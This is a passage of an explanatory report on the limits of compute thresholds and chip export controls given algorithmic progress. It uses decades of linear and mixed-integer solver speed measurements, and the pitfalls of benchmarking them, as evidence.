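# Software-only capability gains and the limits of hardware-based AI governance

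## Compute, algorithms and rules based on hardware

Hardware-based AI governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the chips and computing power that go into it. Governments' two main instruments are compute thresholds and chip controls. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an AI model or its developer has extra legal duties. Chip controls are export rules that limit who may buy advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. Both rely on the observation that, over the past decade, performance rose fairly predictably as developers trained larger models on more data with more computation. Over the same decade, researchers also found better training methods, which produce more capable models from the same chips. Such improvements in software, methods or data are usually called algorithmic progress. They gradually weaken any rule that uses the amount of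 hardware as a proxy for capability.

### Measuring a training run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer works through example data and adjusts the parameters a little at each step, until the model's outputs fit the data well. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

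The similar abbreviation FLOP/s stands for operations per second and measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take 100,000 A100s half a year at full speed, and longer in practice because large clusters run well below their rated speed.

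People disagree about what should count toward a model's training compute. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers refine the model in post-training, using selected examples or rewarding good answers. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. Yet by estimates they cite, such refinements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their advice is now dated. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A ranking by training compute would therefore place GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, the older model.

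### Hardware, spending and algorithms

The capability of the model a developer can train depends on how much the developer spends, how many operations each dollar buys, and how much capability each operation yields. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express this as two functions. An investment of i dollars gives a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h represents the price-performance of hardware. That budget gives performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents the efficiency of the algorithms. Data quality usually counts as part of algorithmic efficiency, since better data also lowers the compute that a given result requires.

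Spending and hardware are well documented. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5 times a year. The performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so higher spending and better price-performance together roughly account for the growth in compute, although the figures cover different periods. Most of that growth came from higher spending. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

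CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 that the previous decade's growth in training compute could not last, because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of moving data among so many processors. As far as the data series are comparable, growth did slow, from roughly eightfold a year between 2012 and 2018 (300,000-fold in total) to fivefold a year since 2020. Even at the slower rate, the compute used in the largest training runs has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

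No comparable measure exists for algorithms. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which popularized the 300,000-fold figure, described algorithmic innovation and data as difficult to track, but compute as "unusually quantifiable".

### Why regulators chose hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through hardware. It rates compute, data, algorithms and talent on four properties that make an input easier to govern: how easily outsiders can detect it, how easily its holder can keep others from using it, how well a regulator can measure it, and how few suppliers control it. Compute rates high on all four, and no other input rates high on any. Algorithms rate low on detection and exclusion, and data rates low on detection and concentration of supply. Talent does worst on measurement,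 because nobody has a good way to compare researchers numerically.

The ratings are judgments, but the physical facts behind compute's high marks are solid. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling and is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm can be copied freely. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. When they wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still traced the chips' manufacture almost entirely to a single company in Taiwan.

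Counting chips from outside takes some guesswork. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) notes that the worldwide total is based on financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales numbers are often unavailable. Finding a data center also does not reveal what its owner runs there.

Of these properties, thresholds depend mostly on quantifiability. A developer can estimate the training compute of a planned run before it starts, when there is no model to test yet, and a cloud provider can help verify the figure. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend thresholds, such as the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP lines in European and American rules, as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. The precautions should then depend on the results of that examination. Chip controls, the best known of which are the US restrictions on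 sales to China, depend on excludability and concentrated supply. They leave the buyer with fewer or slower chips for every purpose, including inference (running a trained model).

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes limits on total operations from limits on hardware capacity, which restrict operations per second. Someone under a capacity limit can still perform more total operations by running the chips for longer. Barnett's example is a cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second, about the capacity of five H100s. Running at full speed for a year, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and they would need more than 600 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Running chips for longer is therefore not a practical way around a cap that tight, but better algorithms might be.

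*The LLM Mirage*, a critique from January 2026, argues that compute-centered rules persist because agencies already know how to write export controls as thresholds and enforce them through shipment licenses. Its main objection is that policymakers went from recognizing compute as a practical bottleneck for frontier research to treating it as a proxy for the risk that someone turns AI into a weapon. Sastry and colleagues concede a good part of this. They point to AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures at a superhuman level after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. Hardware controls were never well suited to specialized models of this kind.

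### Effective compute

Effective compute puts hardware and algorithms on one scale. Let C be physical compute. Let A be the efficiency factor, meaning how many times less compute a new method needs than the method of a chosen base year to reach the same result. Then

E = C × A

where E is the compute that someone with base-year methods would need in order to match the new result. In the terms of *From AGI to ASI* (2026), better algorithms act as if the fleet of chips had grown.

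Hernandez and Brown (2020) made early use of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much computation it took to train an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The best design needed 25 times less than AlexNet by 2018 and 44 times less by 2019. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold by 2018, so they estimated that effective compute had grown by a factor of 300,000 × 25, or 7.5 million. They called this estimate speculative because it applies a factor from image recognition to AI in general.

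Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the base year, and the compute needed for a given result then falls threefold each year, the approximate rate that Barnett takes from earlier research. After three years, A = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the same 10^25 FLOP gives the developer 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to physical compute, C, so this developer stays well below it. If physical compute has also grown fivefold a year, C is 125 times larger and effective compute, E, reaches 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP. A newcomer who only wants to match the original model needs 10^25 ÷ 27, or 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly 2,000 chip-weeks on A100s at full speed, compared with 53,000 for the original.

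The value of A in the formula depends on which result is being matched, and it can also depend on the size of the run. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites experiments in which a newer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. When gains vary with scale like this, a single value of A is right for only one scale. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute in rules for now, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

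### Cheaper capability and greater capability

People debating algorithmic progress often treat two quantities as one. On a graph of capability against compute, better algorithms move the curve left, so that a fixed capability takes less compute, and up, so that fixed compute gives more capability. A measures the leftward shift directly. Calculating the upward shift requires both A and the slope of the curve, which is how much capability rises each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor.

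Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a test score. A 27-fold efficiency gain then adds 10 × log10(27), or about 14 points, for a developer whose hardware stays the same. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 2 points, the same efficiency gain adds fewer than 3. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later methods could greatly reduce the compute they need but could raise their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

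Efficiency gains are harder to measure when a system does something for the first time, because no older system reached the same level and could serve as a comparison. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to the level of AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute, though nobody ran that experiment. Because this kind of reduction in compute can't be observed, they believe that observed efficiency gains understate algorithmic progress.

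Most published rates of algorithmic progress describe how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several of them. One estimate is that the pre-training compute for language models halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and another is that the compute for image classification halves every 9 months.

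This is the relevant figure for a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two consequences of the falling compute requirement. Regulators must lower the threshold if developers can train a dangerous model below it. Such training can also move to small clusters that nobody monitors and, in the extreme case, to a single consumer graphics card. Heim and Koessler stress that cheaper chips, by contrast, bring more developers up to the threshold but do not change what a model trained at the threshold can do. For a cap on hardware, the relevant figure is the rise in capability at fixed compute. Rivals of a country whose stock of chips cannot grow will want to know how much its models will still improve each year.

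### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe how both movements of the curve affect developers with different budgets. They call the leftward movement the access effect, because more actors can afford to train a model of a given capability. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They call the upward movement the performance effect, because all developers, including the richest, get a better model for the same money.

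Their example has a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". After one round of improvements the large investor can, after another the company can, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large investor has gone well beyond X, so it keeps its lead even as the capability spreads.

That result assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of new methods at the same time, and that the only way to get a capable model is to train it. Pilz and colleagues go on to relax these assumptions. In practice, the leading firms have raised their budgets faster than others and keep many methods secret, which widens the gap. Theft and the public release of a model's parameters narrow it. A ceiling on useful performance also reduces the lead, because the leader cannot get past it while followers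 catch up.

Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency per dollar, which combines gains from better chips and better algorithms. Their measure also needs adjusting for chip controls, because a country cut off from new chips gets the algorithmic gains but few of the hardware gains, while its rivals get both. Its models improve every year, but it cannot catch up through algorithms alone as long as its rivals use methods at least as good and extra compute keeps improving models.

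Sastry and colleagues argue that the damage from algorithmic progress depends largely on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. A steady lead may be enough for a government worried about a rival power, but it does not help one that wants to prevent anyone from training a model able to design a pathogen. That ability requires a fixed level of absolute capability, and the access effect keeps lowering the budget needed to reach it.

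The time such a government has is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, 10^23 FLOP will suffice after a little over six years; if it falls by a factor of 60, that will take about twenty months. A legislature can revise a law within six years but may not be able to pass one in twenty months. The record for AI models is short and patchy, so it is useful to add older evidence from fields such as optimization software, where people have timed old and new programs on the same machine. Together, this evidence can help estimate how fast capability grows on fixed hardware and whether that leaves thresholds and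 chip controls enough time to work.

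## Timing old and new optimization solvers, 1987 to 2020

Optimization solvers are programs that find the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to assign aircraft to an airline's routes. They are useful for measuring software progress because every version that finds the best plan reaches the same best value, which lets researchers compare versions by time alone. Developers have also kept old versions and large libraries of customers' problems, so a researcher can run a program from 1991 on a much newer computer and time it against its successors.

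### Linear and mixed-integer programs

A linear program (LP) asks for the highest or lowest value of a linear objective under linear constraints. Suppose a workshop makes x desks and y bookcases a day. A desk earns $50 and takes 6 hours of labor and 1 sheet of plywood. A bookcase earns $40 and takes 4 hours and 2 sheets. With 24 hours of labor and 6 sheets of plywood a day, the workshop has to

maximize 50x + 40y

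subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The best plan is 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases, which earns $210.

In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some variables must be whole numbers. If the workshop cannot sell half a bookcase, it might round down to 3 desks and 1 bookcase, which earns $190. Rounding up to 2 bookcases would take 26 hours of labor, more than the workshop has. The best whole-number plan, 4 desks and no bookcases, earns $200, but rounding the LP answer cannot produce it.

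With two variables, anyone can check every plan by hand. Real models often contain hundreds of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a factory, and 50 of them allow about 10^15 combinations. MILPs are therefore much harder than LPs of the same size. They are also the problems businesses most often need to solve.

### How solvers save work

George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 was the first practical way to solve LPs. On a graph, the workshop's constraints enclose an area with four corners: no production, 4 desks, 3 desks with 1.5 bookcases, and 3 bookcases. If such a problem has a best plan, at least one corner is a best plan. The simplex method starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better ones until no neighbor is better. Here it can go from no production to 4 desks ($200) and then to 3 desks with 1.5 bookcases ($210), where it stops without visiting the fourth corner.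 This saves a great deal of work on large models, which have too many corners to list. Even so, the first nontrivial application, a diet problem with 77 variables, took 120 person-days by hand (Bixby 2012, *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*).

Dantzig's original version is now known as the primal simplex method. Carlton Lemke proposed the dual simplex method in 1954. It starts from a plan that would be optimal except that it breaks some constraints, then repairs the violations. Its main advantage is that when someone adds a constraint, the solver can continue from the previous answer instead of starting over.

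Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, approach the best corner through the inside of the permitted area. They became practical after Narendra Karmarkar's work in 1984. Each step requires solving a large system of equations, but even huge models need few steps. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 29 million variables that the commercial solver CPLEX first solved in 2009. Each step took 56 hours and the whole run took 139 days, so it needed only about 60 steps. Developers can also divide the work of a step among several processors, which they have barely managed with the simplex method. Most solvers finish with a "crossover", a simplex computation that moves to an exact corner.

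For MILPs, nearly all solvers use branch-and-bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and solves the resulting LP, called the relaxation. For the workshop this gives $210 with 1.5 bookcases, so no whole-number plan can earn more than $210. The solver then splits the problem in two:

- With at least 2 bookcases, the LP gives 2 desks and 2 bookcases, which is a whole-number plan worth $180.
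- With at most 1 bookcase, the LP gives 3⅓ desks and 1 bookcase, worth $206.67. The solver has to split this branch again. At most 3 desks gives $190, and at least 4 desks gives the $200 plan.

After five LPs, or five "nodes" of the search tree, the solver has proved that $200 is the best possible. On a large problem, it saves work by skipping branches. Once it has a plan worth $200, it can discard any branch whose LP value is no higher, however many plans that branch contains. Solvers also use heuristics, quick methods that look for a good plan early so that the solver can discard more branches.

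Cutting planes are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number plan. Adding one eighth of the workshop's labor constraint to one quarter of its plywood constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum must be at most 4. If the solver adds x + y ≤ 4 to the LP, the best corner becomes 4 desks and no bookcases, so the solver doesn't need to branch. Ralph Gomory developed general methods for generating such cuts around 1960.

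Presolve simplifies the model before the main search by removing redundant variables and constraints and tightening the limits on the rest. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) gives a tiny example that amounts to maximizing x + y, where 2x + 2y ≤ 1 and x and y may be any whole numbers, positive or negative. Branch-and-bound never finishes, because however often the solver splits the problem, some branch still allows x + y = 0.5. Dividing the constraint by 2 and rounding down gives x + y ≤ 0, which solves the problem immediately. The example came from a customer's model with only 51 variables, on which the solver had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million nodes.

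### Bixby's measurements for linear programming

Robert Bixby founded the company that released CPLEX in 1988 and twenty years later co-founded its competitor Gurobi. Much of the evidence on solver progress before 2010 therefore comes from someone who was selling the software. Bixby also had every old version and a large collection of customers' models, which an outsider would have lacked.

In the LP studies, Bixby and colleagues ran successive CPLEX versions on the same models, so that differences in running time came from the software. They estimated the improvement in machines separately. Koch and colleagues summarize the result for 1987 to 2001 as a speedup by a factor of about 1,000 from machines and another 1,000 from algorithms. The combined speedup of about a million would reduce a year of computing to about half a minute.

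Bixby updated the figures in 2004. Between 1988 and 2004, software improvements made solving about 3,300 times faster and hardware improvements about 1,600 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 5.3 million times. By this measure, software had improved about twice as much as hardware. For each model, Bixby tried the primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier methods and counted only the fastest. *Linear Programming* (Bixby, 2022), a set of slides, compares the old primal simplex method with the best of the three. The factor of 3,300 therefore reflects both better code and the freedom to choose another method.

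The choice of method can greatly affect how long a solver takes. In the late 1980s, United Airlines offered to buy computers from Cray Research if anyone could solve a model for assigning its aircraft, with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. CPLEX 1.0 ran on a Cray supercomputer for seven hours and got stuck. Bixby later timed several methods on this model, all within CPLEX 3.0 and on one workstation. The primal simplex method took 27,765 seconds, a standard dual simplex method 2,440, and the barrier method 1,400. A dual simplex method with a better rule for choosing the next edge, called steepest-edge pricing, took 273 seconds, making it about 100 times faster than the primal simplex method.

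Progress was uneven. Between 1997 and 2001, the average LP speed-up on 677 models was only 2.3, though it exceeded 20 on models with more than 500,000 constraints. The test sets differ, but this suggests that most of the 3,300-fold gain came earlier in the 1990s, when dual simplex and barrier methods matured. In 2012 Bixby wrote that the standard LP algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004. According to the 2022 slides, that lull lasted until about 2015, and simplex methods then became three times faster on large models over the following seven years. During an earlier lull in the mid-1980s, just before the fastest progress on record, experts generally thought LP software had gone about as far as it could.

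### The claim of a 43-million-fold gain

The best-known number in this field comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 US federal report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of senior scientists who advise the president. A one-page box in the report, titled "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", credits its main example to Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin. A production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 with the computers and linear programming algorithms of the time. In 2003 it took about one minute, which is 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

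Bixby's slides contain what is almost certainly the same example, a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002, Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on it, using a computer with a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 processor. The run took 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. The 2003 version was about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version.

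The figure of 82 years comes from multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, because a 1988 computer was about 1,000 times slower than the Pentium. The result is 81.6 years. The federal report doesn't identify the solver or give the size of the model, but the kind of model, the two years, the final solution time of one minute, the algorithmic factor and the 82 years all match Bixby's slides. The claim thus rests on one instance, and its starting point was calculated rather than timed on a 1988 machine.

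The instance is also far from typical. Its speed-up is 13 times the 3,300-fold average that Bixby found for a set of LPs over almost the same period. Between 1997 and 2003 alone, CPLEX became about 90 times faster on this model, whereas the average gain on the 677 LPs between 1997 and 2001 was 2.3-fold. Its size may be part of the reason, since the largest models gained most in those years. On the 2015 slide, Bixby adds that the algorithm was Dantzig's primal simplex method. If that applies to all three versions, the entire gain came from better implementation of the oldest method.

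The Council presented the model as "just one example" but used it to support a much broader claim, that in many areas algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson, 2021) points out that the supporting data came from linear solvers. The Council conceded that the improvement was hard to quantify for speech recognition, translation and chess. The only other figure it gave, also from Grötschel, was a roughly 30,000-fold gain for mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008.

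### The 30,000-fold gain for mixed-integer programs

This second figure has a much broader basis. In late 2007, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11 (2007), on a bank of identical computers. The test set had 1,892 real-world models according to the 2012 article and 1,852 according to the slides. Bixby started with a library of 2,791 models and removed easy ones, near-duplicates and a few whose LPs were too hard. Each version had a time limit of 30,000 seconds per model, a little over eight hours.

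Bixby then compared each version with the next in four steps:

1. Take every model that at least one of the two versions solved.
2. Divide the older version's time by the newer one's, and use the 30,000-second limit where a version failed.
3. Take the geometric mean of these ratios. For two models, this is the square root of the product, so a 100-fold gain on one and no gain on the other average to 10-fold.
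4. Multiply the means of all eleven comparisons.

The speedups from the eleven version-to-version steps multiply to 29,530. The two largest came from version 3.0 in 1994, which had a mature dual simplex method and was nearly 5.5 times faster than its predecessor, and version 6.5 in 1998, which was more than 10 times faster. Together with a 3.1-fold gain from version 1.2 to 2.1, these account for a factor of about 170. The other eight steps average about 1.9 each.

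The 1998 jump came mostly from old ideas. Researchers had published theory on cutting planes and related techniques for some thirty years, and two teams had shown in the 1980s that these techniques solved problems that ordinary branch-and-bound could not. Commercial solvers still used the basic search methods of the 1970s. For version 6.5, the CPLEX developers aimed to add as much of this earlier research as they could. A supply-chain model from Bixby's slides shows the combined effect of that release and later ones. CPLEX 5.0, released in 1997, searched 489,870 nodes and took almost an hour. CPLEX 11 added 215 cuts and finished in 0.63 seconds after 12 nodes.

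Comparing the first and last versions directly gives a far smaller speed-up. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that timed CPLEX 1.2 against CPLEX 11.0 on 1,734 MILPs and found an average speed-up of 67.9. The gap between 68 and 29,530 is mostly due to how the two calculations treat models that the old version could not finish. Lodi also counted solved models, which avoids that problem. Given 30,000 seconds per model on the same hardware, CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% of 1,852 models and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67.1%.

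Other studies of CPLEX cover shorter periods. Bixby and colleagues tested 758 models and found that version 8.0 (2002) was on average about 12 times as fast as version 5.0 (1997). On models that had taken version 5.0 more than 27 hours, it was on average 528 times as fast. Achterberg and Wunderling continued the series to version 12.5 (2012) and found a further 4.7-fold speedup on 2,928 models.

After 2009 Bixby measured Gurobi, whose first version was about as fast as CPLEX 11. The published gains for the same releases kept changing, presumably because the test library did. Bixby gave the improvement from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 as 16.2-fold in 2012, 12.8-fold in the 2015 slides, and 9.3-fold in Bixby (2017), a later version of *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. By then the total gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 7.0 was 43-fold. Multiplying this by the earlier 29,530 gave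 a software gain of about 1.3 million-fold since 1991.

Bixby used these totals to ask audiences whether it is better to run today's software on a 1991 computer or 1991 software on today's computer. The answer was today's software on the 1991 computer, which would be about 400 times as fast according to the 2015 slides and about 300 times as fast according to the 2017 slides. The calculation relies on the multiplied factors, and nobody seems to have run the experiment.

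### Which techniques mattered most

To find out where the gains came from, developers turn techniques off one at a time and measure how much slower the solver becomes. In a 2007 study, Bixby and Edward Rothberg found that the solver took about ten times as long on average without presolve at the start of the search. Only cutting planes mattered more. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Bixby and Rothberg disabled the families of cuts one by one, performance fell most without Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest family. These cuts had been in the literature since 1960, but commercial developers left them unused for decades.

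These factors cannot simply be multiplied into a total. Koch and colleagues explain that techniques support each other. When one presolve step removes some variables, another can remove more. Techniques also overlap, so if a developer switches one component off, the others often do part of its work and the test understates its value.

### The best solvers of 2001 and 2020

Bixby's studies followed one product at a time. Koch and colleagues wanted to measure how much the whole field had improved, so they compared the best old solver with the best new one on each problem. They chose this method because the leading solvers could have nearly equal average times but differ by a factor of up to 1,000 on a single problem, and a user with access to several would pick the fastest.

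The old group consisted of CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14 (2002) and, for LPs only, MOSEK 3.2 (2003). The new group consisted of CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11 (both 2020), with MOSEK 8.1 (2017) and COPT 1.4 (2020) added for LPs. All ran with default settings on an eight-core Intel i7-9700K desktop with 64 GB of memory. The team ran the new solvers on one thread and on up to eight threads, and kept the better time. The old solvers ran on one thread, except for the LP barrier methods in Xpress and MOSEK. The measured software gain therefore includes some benefit from extra processor cores that much of the old code could not use.

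Koch and colleagues measured hardware separately by running unchanged software on a still-working 870 MHz Pentium III and a newer i7. On 33 LPs, the CPLEX 7 barrier method ran 21 times faster on the i7, with a range from 16 to nearly 47. The second test used CPLEX's network simplex method, which had apparently not changed in twenty years, since versions 7.0 and 12.10 took exactly the same number of steps on every problem. Their slides for the same project list average times of 1,146 seconds on the Pentium and 56 seconds on the i7, again a factor of about 20. That factor applies to one task on an otherwise idle machine. With all the i7's cores busy, the average rose to 121 seconds, which cut the speedup by more than half.

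Most of the LPs came from benchmarks that Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University maintains. The others included relaxations of MILPs and three models from the team's own energy research. Koch and colleagues took the MILPs from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, the field's standard public library. They left out MILPs that the new solvers could not solve within six hours, a few that caused numerical trouble, and those solved too quickly to time properly. This left 60 LPs and 339 MILPs. Within 24 hours, both groups of solvers, old and new, solved 56 of the LPs but only 105 of the MILPs.

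On the problems that both old and new solvers solved, software improvements from 2001 to 2020 made solving LPs about 9 times faster on average and MILPs about 50 times faster. Multiplying by the 20-fold gain from hardware gives total speedups of about 180 and 1,000. The old solvers were not faster on any problem. Of the problems they finished within a day, the one that took them longest took the new solvers less than three minutes.

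Speed-ups varied widely across individual MILPs. The following examples compare old software on the Pentium III with new software on the i7, so their speed-ups include the hardware gain.

| Problem | Old time (s) | New time (s) | Old nodes | New nodes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mas76 | 198 | 3.50 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 57 |
| air05 | 440 | 2.11 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 209 |
| qiu | 1,393 | 1.49 | 36,452 | 4,434 | 935 |
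| cap6000 | 268 | 0.10 | 16,768 | 1 | 2,680 |
| neos-1171737 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 28,354 | 1 | 43,725 |

Gains are largest where new cuts and presolve techniques nearly eliminate the search. The new solvers solved 25 of the 339 MILPs at the first node, compared with two for the old solvers. For mas76, where the search tree shrank by only slightly more than half, software gave only about a 3-fold speedup, excluding the hardware gain.

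The average speed-up factor of 50 omits every problem that the old solvers could not finish. Of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, 149 (62%) could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these 149 and finished 123 of them in under ten minutes. Koch and colleagues left them out of the average because any number assigned to an unfinished run would depend on the chosen time limit. They regard the ability to solve such problems at all as the main achievement of the two decades.

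By contrast, the old programs solved all the LPs in the test when given enough time and memory. Theory had advanced little, and the progress came from better handling of sparse data, better presolve and parallel barrier methods. A ninefold gain is compatible with Bixby's statement that LP algorithms barely improved between 2004 and about 2015, because the comparison starts a few years earlier, ends a few years later, allows eight threads, and picks the best of five solvers instead of following one. Koch and colleagues also note that a given algorithm in a given solver often did not get faster.

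### Newer solvers and graphics processors

Since 2019 several Chinese companies have entered a market that American and European firms had dominated. Huang and colleagues, writing in about 2025, report that Cardinal Operations' COPT and Huawei's OptVerse held first and second place in both of Mittelmann's LP benchmarks. On MIPLIB 2017, COPT, OptVerse and Huawei's TAYLOR took the top three places. They warn that developers tune their solvers to these public benchmarks, so the rankings may not hold for a customer's own models. Even so, the newcomers reached the top of these rankings within about five years, although the established solvers had decades of work behind them and were mostly closed-source.

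Researchers have also trained neural networks to make choices inside a solver, such as where to branch or which cuts to add. In a 2021 study, Vinod Nair and colleagues obtained smaller search trees and better results than the open-source solver SCIP. Huang and colleagues found that such gains were often limited to narrow families of problems, and that models trained on small problems performed poorly on large ones.

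Graphics processors (GPUs), which developers use to train most AI models, played no part in the gains up to 2020. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MILP solver that used them. GPUs work best when thousands of cores perform the same operation on dense blocks of numbers, but the matrices in simplex and barrier methods consist mostly of zeros, and each node in a MILP search may require a different computation.

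For LPs, researchers got around this with a different algorithm. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method takes many steps that each need little computation, mainly multiplying a matrix by a vector, which a GPU can do quickly. It avoids the large systems of equations that barrier methods solve. Haihao Lu and colleagues implemented it in cuPDLP and cuPDLP-C. Huang and colleagues report clear advantages over simplex and barrier solvers on extremely large LPs, though the answers are less precise, with typical error tolerances of about one part in 10,000. They judged GPUs much less practical for MILPs, and most mainstream commercial solvers did not yet use them.

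The GPU methods also make it harder to separate software gains from hardware gains. Koch and colleagues could attribute a factor of 20 to machines because the old programs still ran on the new processor. But an LP program from 2001 gains nothing from a GPU, and the new method depends on one for much of its speed, so the speedup can't be attributed entirely to either the algorithm or the chip.

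## How solver benchmarks mislead

Researchers have published gains of 68-fold and 29,530-fold for the same two CPLEX versions, and the difference is not due to an arithmetic mistake. A benchmark requires choosing a time limit, a set of problems, a kind of average and a machine, and these choices can change the result by a factor of hundreds. Optimization researchers have documented these effects unusually well, partly because competing companies check each other's claims. Most of the effects also occur in other fields, including AI.

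### Runs that never finish

An old solver may need years for a problem that a new one finishes in minutes, so every test has a time limit. Suppose an old program would take 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 seconds on three problems, and its successor takes 1, 10 and 100 seconds. The speed-ups are 10, 100 and 10,000, and their geometric mean is 215. A researcher who stops each run after 10,000 seconds never learns the old program's third time and has to deal with the gap somehow:

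- Leaving the third problem out gives a mean of 32.
- Counting the unfinished run as 10,000 seconds gives 46.
- Counting it as ten times the limit, a penalty that researchers call PAR10, gives 100.

Capping the old program's time at the limit understates the gain whenever the new program finishes, because the old one needed at least that long. Leaving out the problems the old program failed to solve usually understates the gain too, since old programs tend to fail where the gain is largest. A penalty for unsolved problems can overstate or understate it. With a limit of 100,000 seconds and a hundredfold penalty, the same three problems give an estimated gain of 464, more than twice the true figure.

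Koch and colleagues tried these methods on their own results for the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set. The speed-up of the best new solvers over the best old ones came out as follows:

| Time limit | Unfinished run counts as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Strictly speaking, even 335 is too low an average for this set, since an old solver still running after a day might have needed a year. But the figure depends heavily on how long the researchers were willing to wait and how many hard problems they included. They concluded that a researcher can inflate it at will by raising the limit or the penalty, so they kept unfinished runs out of their 50-fold average.

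Earlier studies have the same weakness. Achterberg and Wunderling (2013), in *Mixed Integer Programming*, found average speed-ups of up to 78.6 times on models that were challenging for the older version of CPLEX. Koch and colleagues consider even this an underestimate, because the old version hit the 10,000-second limit on 732 models and the new one on only 87.

Researchers also discard problems that are solved too quickly to time accurately. Raising this lower cutoff increases the average speed-up, because problems that were already quick to solve have gained the least.

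### Choosing the problems

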